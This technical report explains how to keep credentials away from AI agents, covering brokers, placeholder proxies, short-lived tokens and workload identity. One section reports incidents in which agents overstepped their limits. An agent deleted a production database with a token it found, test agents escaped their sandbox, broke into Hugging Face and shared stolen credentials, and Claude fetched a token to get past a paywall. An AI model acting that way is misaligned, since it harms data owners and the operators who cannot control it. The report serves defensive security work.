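Attaching no role is the most reliable option because it leaves the code no role credentials to collect. BeyondTrust recommends it for Code Interpreter and Custom Browser when the code inside doesn't need to call AWS. If the invoice agent needs to add up a spreadsheet, for example, the harness can pass the spreadsheet to an interpreter with no role and read back the total. Runtime and Harness are harder to protect because AWS requires a role for both.

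Blocking access to the metadata endpoint makes most sense for tools that fetch web pages. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* suggests that tools filter addresses or accept only those on a list. According to Bishop Fox, the Atlassian server's developers fixed their flaw with a list of permitted domains. A list of forbidden text is much weaker, as AWS's own filter in Code Interpreter showed. The tool should also check the IP address that a domain name resolves to, a check Mohiuddin found missing in vulnerable servers. Access is harder to block for tools that run code, particularly in Runtime, where the agent's own software may need the endpoint. In Runtime, a customer can at least require the session token.

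A custom service account limits what an attacker can do with a stolen token, though the token is just as easy to steal. If Unit 42's agent had run under an account that could read only one folder of invoices, the researchers would have got only those invoices. On AWS, the equivalent is a narrow execution role. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AgentCore's starter toolkit could instead read all the account's storage and every secret in its secret store.

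Restricting DNS is worth doing, but it matters only after the code has something to send. It would not have stopped the Sonrai researcher, who read the output directly. Restricting DNS also protects data other than credentials, which narrowing the role does not always do. If the invoice agent has to read customer records to do its job, limiting where its code can send them is one of the few defences left.

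Sonrai Security prefers the gateway. A developer writes a function for each operation the agent needs, such as looking up an order by its number. The function runs elsewhere, under its own role, and AgentCore's gateway passes the agent's requests to it. A company can then forbid custom code interpreters throughout its organisation, or allow only approved agents to use them. AWS has made such rules easier to apply. AgentCore did not support access policies attached to resources when Sonrai wrote its report, but customers have been able to set organisation-wide limits on access to these resources since November 2026, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

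The drawback, as with least privilege in general, is that somebody has to foresee every operation. An agent exploring unfamiliar data may need to run code it has just written, and that code may need access to the data. A company could copy the relevant data into an interpreter with no role, if there isn't too much of it, or give the interpreter a role that can only read that data.

The invoice agent can combine several of these remedies by running its calculations in an interpreter with no role and sending its order lookups and draft payments through fixed functions. The Runtime that hosts it still needs a role, but that role needs few permissions beyond calling the model and the gateway.

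## Do AI agents misuse credentials they find without being attacked?

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's production database using a token that nobody had given it for that task. No attacker was involved, and neither the company nor its provider mentions a hostile document. Other cases followed that summer, most of them in laboratory tests.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how an agent made by Cursor and running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential mismatch on 24 April. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system where developers try out changes. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, though nobody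 had asked it to. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The volume turned out to hold the production database and its backups, so both were deleted.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says Railway gave no warning that the token also permitted everything else, and that PocketOS would never have stored it if anyone had known.

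Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He and Crane agree that the agent found a long-lived token on a developer's machine and that the token had far more authority than its purpose required. They disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be limited to a single environment. He concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

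A token limited to staging would have stopped the agent. But changing a live service's domains presumably requires a token that works in production. None of the token limits Abdelwahab lists would allow domain changes while blocking deletions, so Crane's complaint seems right on that point.

Written rules didn't prevent the deletion. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. That rule didn't strictly cover deleting a volume, which isn't a Git command. The "confession" that news reports emphasized is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards and it need not match whatever produced the action.

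When Crane wrote the post, more than 30 hours later, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the database, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed this. Users had always had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but deletions made through its programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface (Railway, 2026). The delay makes a mistaken deletion much less harmful, but it would not stop an agent from using the same token to copy the data or change a setting.

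Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens for projects the user selects and leaves none on disk. Using it would have kept this token away from this agent. But an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so the claim that the server's fixed list of tools makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

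In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents ran in an isolated environment with their usual safeguards off. Some escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told the agents to attack software, which is not ordinary office work, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that credentials were involved at almost every stage, beginning with training sessions two months earlier. Artifactory, in the table below, is a service that stores software packages. OpenAI let the agents install packages from its own copy of the service.

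| Date in 2026 | Credential | How agents got it | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | A Hugging Face user's token | Its owner had left it exposed online | Tried to find a file missing from the task |
| 26 May | Six more users' tokens | Exposed online | Created a repository and a relay for web traffic |
| 26 June | An Artifactory credential shared by many sessions | OpenAI had supplied it for installing packages | Exploited a flaw to turn it into an administrator credential, then created a permanent user |
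| 10 July | 14 Hugging Face users' credentials | A public dataset | Checked that they allowed changes, then passed them to other agents |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's own production credentials | Machines the agents had broken into | Downloaded private data and four private code repositories |
| 19 July | The key that signs Artifactory's administrator tokens | Earlier agents had left it in storage that anyone could read | Made a new administrator token |

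OpenAI gave its agents only the shared Artifactory credential. It was meant for installing packages, but it also let agents write files, which they used to leave one another messages. A read-only credential would have prevented that use. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new sessions on 5 and 6 July, but within days agents had reached the internet through a different flaw in Artifactory. After the last stage, responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

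OpenAI couldn't have withheld the Hugging Face users' tokens from the agents, because the users had already published them. The users could have revoked the tokens, or OpenAI's network could have blocked the agents from the internet, as it was supposed to.

Inside Hugging Face, the damage depended on what each credential permitted. One agent obtained a machine's temporary credentials from its metadata endpoint and could read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for secrets. Another agent used a compromised machine's token to read a secret belonging to the company's access-management tool, and learned of about 54 further destinations from it. According to Virtualization Review (2026), Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and service credentials, but found no sign that they had altered any public model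 or dataset.

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. At the attack's peak, over 90% of the 533 active agents joined soon after they found the board.

Most of those 700 agents don't quite count as acting without outside influence, because they had read messages from other agents that asked for help and offered working credentials. This resembles prompt injection, even though no human wrote the messages. Agents that looked for credentials on their own are better evidence. One of them tried a stranger's token on 13 May because its task lacked a file.

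### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour that July in a hacking exercise on simulated networks, where agents could use the real internet to download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent posted public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse accounts it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) adds that its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. It used the token to check whether a system in the exercise was contacting GitHub for updates.

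AISI had authorised the agents to attack only the simulated networks, and the task named several systems as off limits. But AISI had not told them what they were allowed to do on the internet. It now plans to restrict network access in these exercises, which would have stopped the agents from reusing the accounts and the token.

In a test by the security firm Irregular, an OpenAI model found credentials for a real website and used them to operate it. OpenAI says the model had been told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it, and the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. The model apparently thought the site was part of the exercise. If so, its use of the credentials was broadly consistent with its instructions. Network isolation or an invented name that nobody could register would have prevented this.

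Anthropic disclosed similar incidents from cybersecurity tests that were also connected to the internet by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one incident, a model took credentials from a security company and used them to reach more systems. Another model stopped after identifying its target as unrelated to the test.

### A token from a state website

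Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. In the one that concerns credentials, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic did not name the organisations affected and judged the real-world impact minimal.

A case that fits this description became public two weeks later in Axios's *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) collects the details. Anthropic staff were using Claude to gather public data for a statistics project. An old version of a Georgia state website issued access tokens to visitors, and Claude requested one without being asked to. Claude used the token to retrieve total vote counts that the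 state normally sold. It did not reach the voter registration system or any individual's record.

It is debatable whether this was misuse. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026) reports that Georgia's secretary of state's office said the same information was available on its free Data Hub. The website also gave out the token on request. Anthropic still treated the action as unintended, and Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* notes that the company added safeguards to block similar actions. Removing credentials from the session would have made no difference, because Claude got the token from the website. The state could have stopped issuing such tokens, or Anthropic could have limited the sites that Claude could contact.

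### How often it happens

Nobody has published a rate for how often agents use credentials they find during ordinary work. The PocketOS case is an anecdote, and there is no count of sessions in which an agent found a stray token and didn't use it. The available rates measure broader behaviour.

AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions, only some of which involved credentials, in 10 of its 122 runs. Those 10 were 1 of the 35 runs that used GPT-5.6 Sol and 9 of the 43 (about 21%) that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. The nine Mythos 5 runs are not independent cases, because later agents picked up what an earlier one had left.

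*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a much lower figure. Anthropic's monitoring found that the model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions and gave a subordinate agent extra permissions in fewer than 0.01%. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may need hundreds of them for one job. At that rate, a company whose agents produce a million completions a day could see almost 100 circumvented restrictions a day. Most would probably be trivial, and the figure doesn't separate those that involved credentials.

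Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. However, its first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed on only 9.2 million transcripts, so it may have missed agents that misused passwords inside closed environments.

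An agent's behavior seems to depend heavily on the conditions of the session. OpenAI repeated its hacking evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use, and found that the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary, and customers can't judge the remaining risk without knowing the starting rate. Still, it suggests that the July incident is a poor guide to how often a commercial product would do the same.

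### Why the agents did it

In each of these cases the agent was trying to finish its task, and the credential offered a way past an obstacle. The strongest evidence for this comes from OpenAI. Of the 898 tasks in its evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may have been impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings when the intended tools failed, and that agents probed more as training went on.

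AISI saw something similar. Faulty instructions led some of its agents to believe the exercise had no permitted solution. But other agents went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly, so an impossible task isn't necessary for this behavior.

Pursuing the task explains why an agent looks for a credential, but not why it uses one that belongs to somebody else. Perhaps the agent didn't know that it lacked permission. AISI had set no explicit rule for the internet, the Georgia website issued tokens to visitors, and Crane doesn't mention any label limiting the PocketOS token to domains. A new employee might make the same mistake, though most would probably ask before deleting a volume.

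In other cases the agent seems to have known the limit and ignored it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. This finding draws on the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, which is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. In a direct test, Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, then ran Mythos 5 from the edited version. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes Anthropic's diagnosis, which includes "motivated reasoning" and the company's own failure of operational security.

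If agents misuse credentials because nobody told them the limits, clearer instructions should solve most of the problem, and OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that they help. But instructions will never be enough for a credential that can do serious damage if agents sometimes disregard limits they understand. Keeping the credential out of the session's reach protects it from the session in either case, so the company doesn't need to know which explanation is right.

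### Sessions that read only trusted text

The argument from hostile documents doesn't apply to an agent that reads only text from known authors, like Meta's hypothetical coding agent. But the PocketOS case shows that an agent that hits an obstacle may use whatever credential would remove it. Obstacles such as expired passwords, conflicting settings and missing files are common in trusted work.

Accidental misuse is less of a risk than an attack in one important way, because an attacker can keep trying and aim for the most valuable thing the agent can reach. Anthropic expects the behaviour in its own incidents to be unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for break-ins at other companies, but less reassuring about a company's own systems, since the PocketOS agent was a commercial product doing ordinary work.

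The case for withholding a credential is stronger when the session doesn't need it. PocketOS could have removed the domain token from the developer's machine without affecting the task in staging. The same is true of old keys in forgotten scripts, a colleague's saved login or an administrator's token left over from setup. Even a very low chance of misuse justifies removing credentials like these.

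A credential the agent needs is harder to deal with. OpenAI's agents had to install packages, so some component had to authenticate to Artifactory, but a narrower credential would have been enough. Starting a session with no credentials doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, because an agent with open internet access may find somebody else's token or ask a website for a new one. Limits on the network and on the files an agent can read therefore matter even when every document is trusted.

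Suppose the invoice agent's database password expires and its order lookup fails. An old script on the same machine contains an admin token. No supplier has written anything hostile, but the agent could find the token and use it to reset the password, or to give its own account wider access so that the error doesn't return. If somebody has removed the token, the lookup keeps failing and the invoices wait until an employee renews the password.

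## Can an agent use a credential it never sees?

The invoice agent has to authenticate to the accounting system to draft a payment, but the accounting token can stay outside its session. The agent specifies the service and the action, and a credential broker adds the token.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the accounting system accepts requests over the web and the manufacturer has set up a broker in front of it.

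1. The session asks the broker to create a draft payment and gives the supplier, the amount and the invoice number. The request contains no accounting token.
2. The broker identifies the session that is calling.
3. The broker checks the request against its rules. It might allow only one type of request, to one path at one address, with only the expected fields.
4. The broker takes the accounting token from a secret store and adds it to the request.
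5. The broker sends the request to the accounting system, the only destination its rules permit.
6. The broker records the request, removes any credentials from the response and returns the rest to the session.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that works roughly like this. At step 2, its broker uses the operating system to identify the process on the other end of the connection, so a program can't pose as a different session. At step 3, the broker also rejects any request that already has a login header.

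Strictly speaking, the CapSeal session does hold a credential, a handle that lets it ask the broker to make certain requests. But the handle expires, can be used only a limited number of times and works only on that session's connection, so a thief who found it in a log would gain very little.

Jin and colleagues compared their broker, CapSeal, with two set-ups that gave the agent its secrets directly. When scripted prompts asked for a web service's API key, the agents in those two set-ups revealed it in every trial. The CapSeal agent never did, because it had no key to reveal. Prompts that tried to get the agent to use its credential at a forbidden address failed on all three systems, including the two without a broker, so the experiment can't show that a broker prevents misuse.

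The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request when everything ran locally. A broker elsewhere on the network would also add the time for an extra trip.

### Headers, placeholders and tool servers

In the simplest form of broker, code in the session sends an ordinary request and a proxy adds the login header. Vercel, a web hosting company, does this in the firewall around its sandboxes. When code sends an encrypted request to a listed domain, the firewall adds or replaces the header. According to Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, a developer can also make the header depend on the request's type and path, so the firewall might add the token to requests to read orders but not to requests to delete them. In Cloudflare's similar system (2026), small programs outside the sandbox can attach a GitHub token to each request to GitHub.

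Some programs won't start without a key in their environment. The broker can put a placeholder there, a meaningless string that a proxy replaces with the real secret as the request leaves the network. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer placeholders in their hosted agent services.

In an example from OpenAI, code reads an environment variable that holds a placeholder instead of a GitHub token and puts the placeholder in the login header of a request to GitHub. The proxy replaces it with the real token, and GitHub returns the account's details. If the code prints the variable, it gets only the placeholder. OpenAI uses one list to control which hosts the sandbox may connect to and another to control which of them may receive the secret. An agent can therefore read a supplier's website without the proxy sending the GitHub token there.

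Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes another setting, which controls whether the proxy swaps placeholders in a request's headers, its body or both (the default). Anthropic warns that the body is more exposed, because it often includes material the agent is working on. For example, if an agent put the placeholder in the text of a public comment, the proxy could insert the real token and the service would publish it. Most services read their key from a header, so a developer can usually turn off substitution in the body without losing anything. Docker's placeholders work only in headers, according to its *Manage credentials*. Anthropic also lets a developer skip the list of hosts, but then the proxy can send the secret to any host the sandbox can reach.

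Placeholders don't work when a program has to calculate something from the secret. For example, requests to AWS include a signature computed from the secret key, and a signature computed from a placeholder is wrong. Placeholders also give incomplete protection when a program exchanges its secret for another token. Anthropic's proxy changes only outgoing requests, so the sandbox receives the real new token. Anthropic tells developers to make this exchange themselves and store the new token in the vault.

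For tasks such as signing, OpenAI recommends a tool that keeps its own credential. The developer's application holds the credential and offers the session a function, such as "create a draft payment". Anthropic describes a similar design for MCP servers in its service. In that design, a proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from a vault and calls the outside service, so even the harness never has the credential.

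| Form | What the session has | Where it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy that adds a header | No credential for the service | Services that expect the key somewhere else |
| Placeholder | A meaningless string | Signatures, and trading one token for another |
| Tool server | The name of a tool | Jobs for which nobody has written a tool |

A tool server gives the developer the most control over what the session can do, but only if the tool is narrow. Docker's sandboxes, for example, can connect code to an SSH agent, which is an ordinary program, not an AI agent, that holds login keys for remote machines. The code can't copy a key, but it can request a signature and use it to log in to any machine that accepts the key and that the network rules let it reach. Jin and colleagues considered this too much authority. Their broker runs the remote command itself, and only if the command fits an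 approved template and the remote machine proves its identity.

### The CB4A draft

Most of these products appeared separately, each with its own vocabulary. Hartman proposed a general design in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (March 2026), an Internet-Draft, which is a working document for the body that develops the internet's technical standards. Internet-Drafts last six months at most, and this version expired on 30 September.

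The draft sets out three models:

| Model | What the agent receives | Main weakness | Hartman's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: proxy gateway | No credential for the service | Every request makes an extra trip, and nothing works if the proxy fails | Use where the service lacks support for safer tokens |
| B: short-lived token | A narrow token that lasts seconds to minutes | The agent holds a working credential until it expires | Use by default |
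| C: scheduled revocation | The real long-lived credential, which the broker cancels afterwards | The credential stays valid if the cancellation fails | Use only for old services with no alternative |

Only model A fulfils the promise in Hartman's overview that the agent never holds real credentials. Hartman prefers model B because requests go straight to the service, so no proxy has to handle all the traffic. This makes sense for a company with thousands of agents. Model A is safer for a session that reads strangers' documents, because an attacker who gets a model B token can use it from another machine until it expires, unless the broker has bound it to a key the attacker lacks.

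CB4A's more original idea is to separate policy from delivery. One component, the Policy Decision Point, decides whether to grant a request and has no access to any credential. Another, the Credential Delivery Point, can fetch credentials but acts only on signed approvals from the first. The decision depends on the agent's identity, its intended action and its past behavior. Routine requests go through automatically, unusual ones go to a person, and destructive ones require that person to authenticate with a physical security key or something equally strong. If the audit log stops working, the broker issues no credentials.

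The agent also has to submit a written reason for each request. The decision component must ignore this reason, because an attacker who controls the agent could make it write a persuasive one. The text is useful only to investigators afterwards.

Separating the decision component from the delivery component helps more against some attacks than others. An attacker who takes over the decision component gets no secrets but can approve any request. With one hijacked agent to make the requests, they could probably obtain any token the delivery component can issue. An attacker who takes over the delivery component can read every credential it handles, regardless of the policy. Hartman lists eleven threats and rates only this one critical.

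Hartman also writes that the same security properties hold at every scale, including for a home user who runs all the components on one computer. That seems wrong, because anyone who gains administrative rights on that computer gets all of them.

A broker is also useless if the agent can bypass it. Hartman recommends blocking direct connections from the agent to the services, because a hijacked agent can't be relied on to use the broker. A company can also compare each service's logs with the broker's to find requests that didn't go through the broker.

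### Corvic's test of its own broker

The fullest published test of a commercial broker comes from its maker. In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested the company's product, Corvic Security Vault, in their own account.

They first divide the danger into a chain of five stages:

1. *Introduction.* Somebody puts a reusable secret in a message, a file or a tool's configuration.
2. *Propagation.* The conversation history, logs, memory and generated code acquire copies.
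3. *Trigger.* An injected instruction, or an ordinary mistake by the model, leads to disclosure or misuse.
4. *Execution.* The credential's permissions allow something harmful.
5. *Persistence.* The secret keeps working outside the session, for whoever has it.

Kenney and colleagues argue that a broker can eliminate the first two stages, because no secret enters the session, but that keeping the secret in the broker does not by itself address the last two. They seem too pessimistic about the fifth stage, because if the secret never leaves the broker, someone who controls only the session has nothing to use elsewhere.

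The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September inside the sandbox where the product runs agents' Python code. Each session could use one connector, a stored record that pairs a service's address with its credential. The first experiment used a connector for FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and mainly searched the sandbox for secrets. The second used a connector for GitHub and mainly tested whether the vault authenticated requests to GitHub and nowhere else.

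They scored 16 probes, each with an expected result written down in advance. Five tested whether the vault tied the credential to its proper host, and one tested whether an authorised request worked. The other ten were two each on environment variables, files, whether the code could see the credential, leaks to other sites, and cloud metadata endpoints.

A sandbox with no network connection would leak nothing and appear secure, so the test needed controls. An authenticated request to GitHub had to succeed (the positive control), and requests to other sites had to arrive without the token (the negative controls).

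All 16 probes gave the expected result:

- GitHub recognised the account, although the code had supplied no login.
- None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained a recognisable secret, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed.
- Three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no token.
- OpenAI's programming interface rejected unauthenticated requests in both experiments, so the vault had not sent it another service's credential.
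- Requests to the AWS and Google Cloud metadata endpoints timed out after six seconds.

The FRED connector failed with a missing-key error because the vault was set up to send the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the web address. Nothing leaked, and the researchers scored a connector's function separately from its security, so the failure doesn't change the 16 out of 16 result. But it does weaken the first experiment, because nothing in it showed that the vault could attach a working credential. Only the GitHub experiment had a positive control that succeeded.

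The researchers acknowledge other limits. They looked for familiar token formats and could have missed an unfamiliar one. They didn't test what happens when a permitted site redirects a request to another address, or when an attacker has taken over a permitted site. They also didn't try to hijack a model, and they name an injection benchmark as the most valuable next step. The experiments therefore show only that, on one day, one product kept two credentials out of the places the researchers searched. An outside tester with a reason to break the product might have chosen different tests.

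Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault. Each score is likelihood times impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many privileges | 20 | 15 |
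| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Badly configured connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are the authors' judgements, which they describe as a guide to priorities and not as probabilities. The order looks about right, with excess privileges and prompt injection as the largest remaining risks. The size of the reductions is harder to accept. Prompt injection falls from 25, which means likelihood and impact were both 5, to 12. Since 12 isn't a multiple of 5, the authors must have lowered the likelihood as well as the impact, yet a vault doesn't change what the model reads. Perhaps they meant the likelihood that an injection does harm, but they didn't test that either.

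### What a broker leaves possible

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) makes the strongest case for brokers. In its design, a completely hijacked agent can use only the narrow permission the broker has granted it. But if a forged invoice led the agent to draft a payment to the wrong account, the broker would still pass it on, because the agent is permitted to draft payments. The broker can check that the account field contains an account number, but it can't check whose account it is without a list of the suppliers' accounts.

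Another approach is to have a person approve each use. Under the protocol in *SUDP* (2026), the user signs one specific operation, and a separate custodian that holds the secret carries out only that operation. An attacker would then have to get the user to sign a harmful request. This approach suits a few large payments much better than hundreds of small lookups.

Data can also leak through a permitted destination, as it did through GitHub in the attack on Copilot. If an agent may post comments there, the broker will add the token even when a comment contains private data. Rules that let the agent read issues but not post comments can reduce this risk. An attacker can also supply a token for their own account on the permitted service and have the agent upload the data there. Docker's proxy overwrites the login header for the services it manages, so the data should end up in the company's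 account instead. A proxy that only swaps placeholders would presumably leave the attacker's token in place.

The service itself may send the credential back. Some services repeat the request's headers in their error messages, and those headers include the real token because the broker added it. Corvic's echo test doesn't cover this, since the three echo services weren't permitted destinations and never received the token.

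Docker's proxy searches responses for placeholder-type secrets that it inserted and masks any it finds. It recognises each secret in its original form and in three common encodings. Docker warns that the proxy may miss copies, because a service might split the secret across two fields or send it over a type of connection that the proxy doesn't inspect. Masking can also make a response unreadable to the program.

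### When attackers breach the broker

A broker is an attractive target because it holds in one place credentials that would otherwise be spread across many sessions. Two breaches show how this can affect customers. Both companies stored other people's credentials so that AI software could use them, though neither was selling a broker of the kind described above.

Braintrust sells a platform for testing and monitoring AI systems, and customers give it the keys they use to call AI models. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, the company discovered on 4 May 2026, after a report of suspicious behaviour, that hackers had got into one of its AWS accounts, which probably gave them access to customers' keys. Braintrust locked the account and emailed customers the next day, telling them to replace their keys. It confirmed that the breach had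 affected at least one customer, and three more reported suspicious spikes in their use of AI models. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that every such tool a company adopts ends up holding a large store of credentials.

The earlier case involved Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small AI applications, where users could store secrets for their applications to use. In its *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024), Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to the service and suspected that the intruder had reached some of those secrets. It didn't say how many, or whether anyone had used them. The company afterwards put the secrets under a key management service and abolished tokens that belonged to a whole organisation, which had made it harder to trace who did what.

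A broker reduces the average number of keys a company loses as long as it is less likely to leak than a typical session. It should be, because it runs fixed code and doesn't follow instructions in a supplier's invoice, as an agent might. Suppose, using invented percentages, that twenty agents each hold one key, and each key has a 5% chance of leaking in a given year. The company loses one key a year on average. If a broker holds all twenty and has a 1% chance of a breach each year, the average falls to a fifth of a key a year, but a breach takes all twenty at once. A company that couldn't survive that loss should split the keys between several brokers, even if that costs more to run.

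The agent may also be able to attack the broker. Docker's broker can fetch a secret by running a helper program on the user's machine, and Docker warns users to keep that program out of any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise, code in the sandbox could alter the helper, and the broker would run the altered version outside the sandbox. Jin and colleagues call their broker a high-value target. They suggest, but haven't built, a version that runs in a protected area of the processor, where even the operating system can't read its memory.

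After a breach, the company that stored the stolen credentials often can't cancel them. Hugging Face revoked some of the exposed tokens because it had issued them, but had to ask users to replace keys issued by other services. Braintrust's customers had to replace their AI keys themselves. OpenAI warns that deleting a credential from its vault neither cancels it at the service that issued it nor stops a session already using it. If the manufacturer's broker is breached, an employee has to log in to the accounting system and cancel the token there, so the manufacturer should know in advance who can do that, including at weekends.

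## How is a short-lived credential issued, limited and bound to its holder?

The accounting token in the manufacturer's broker works until somebody cancels it. A token that expires within an hour is less risky, but a service has to issue a replacement every hour and needs a way to recognise the program requesting it. Using a stored password for this would bring back the "secret zero" problem.

### Proving identity without a password

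A workload identity is an identity that a running program proves by where and how it runs. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used open standard for such identities. SPIRE is software that implements the standard, and SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains how it issues an identity. Suppose the invoice agent's order-lookup tool runs on its own AWS machine.

1. An administrator registers the tool with a SPIRE server. The entry contains an identity and the properties a program must have to receive it, such as a certain user account and file location.
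2. A helper program on the tool's machine proves to the server which machine it is on. On AWS it typically presents an identity document from Amazon, and the server checks the document with AWS.
3. The tool asks the helper for its identity, without presenting any password.
4. The helper gets the caller's process number from the operating system and uses it to look up the process's properties.
5. If the properties match the entry, the helper gives the tool a signed identity document, for example a certificate with a matching private key.

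(SPIFFE calls the helper an "agent", but it is ordinary software.)

The method depends on a platform that can already identify the machine. Without one, the SPIRE server can generate a join token, a one-time password that is still a "secret zero" but expires as soon as the helper uses it.

An identity is only as precise as the properties registered for it. As with Microsoft's list of permitted programs, an entry that lists only a user account and the Python interpreter may give the identity to generated code as well as to the harness. SPIRE can also check which container or Kubernetes service account a process belongs to, so a developer who wants to limit the identity to the order-lookup tool should run that tool in its own container.

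Some systems run further checks before they issue a credential. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft whose authors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, lists evidence from secure hardware, measurements of the software's integrity and the machine's configuration. These checks can catch a tampered program but not a prompt injection, which changes neither the software nor the hardware.

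### From a Kubernetes token to cloud credentials

Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a group of machines, has its own form of workload identity. An administrator creates a service account for a program, and Kubernetes places a signed token in a file that the program can read. The token identifies the service account and the audience, which is the service that should accept it. The token typically lasts an hour, and Kubernetes replaces it before it expires. Older versions of Kubernetes created tokens that never expired, and some of those probably still exist.

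A cloud provider can accept this token in place of a stored key. If the order-lookup tool runs in Kubernetes and needs a file from AWS storage, the exchange works as follows.

1. In advance, an administrator tells AWS to trust tokens signed by this Kubernetes cluster, and writes in the role's policy that only the order-lookup service account may assume the role.
2. The tool sends its Kubernetes token to AWS's token service.
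3. AWS checks the signature against the cluster's public key, then checks the expiry time, the audience and the name of the service account.
4. AWS returns temporary credentials for the role, which last an hour by default.

The company never stores an AWS key in the cluster. But if the administrator names the cluster and not the service account in step 1, any program in the cluster can assume the role. The Kubernetes token is also a bearer token, so code running in the same container can read the file and exchange the token for cloud credentials. This arrangement therefore protects against forgotten keys much better than against a hijacked session.

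Google and Microsoft offer similar but not interchangeable exchanges, usually called workload identity federation. At a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, a working group's chair said the three existing implementations differ and suggested that the group look into the differences, according to the IETF's notes.

### One token exchange

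A workload identity shows which program is calling, but the invoice agent often works for a particular person. When the clerk starts the day's invoices, the orders service may also need to check that this clerk is allowed to see the orders.

Token exchange means trading one token for another with a narrower purpose. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the standard method, known as RFC 8693. The agent's software sends the authorisation server two tokens. The subject token represents the person on whose behalf the request is made, and the actor token represents the program that will act. For the invoice agent, an exchange might look like this:

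| | In the request | In the new token |
|---|---|---|
| User | Subject token for the clerk | The clerk |
| Acting agent | Actor token for the invoice agent | The invoice agent |
| Audience | Orders service | Orders service |
| Scope | Read orders | Read orders |
| Expiry | Not requested | Five minutes after issue |

The authorisation server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy. The clerk's token may list who can act for the clerk, in a field called "may_act", and the server can refuse any other program. Even if the clerk's original token also permitted draft payments, the new token doesn't, and the accounting system should reject the new token anyway because it is for a different audience.

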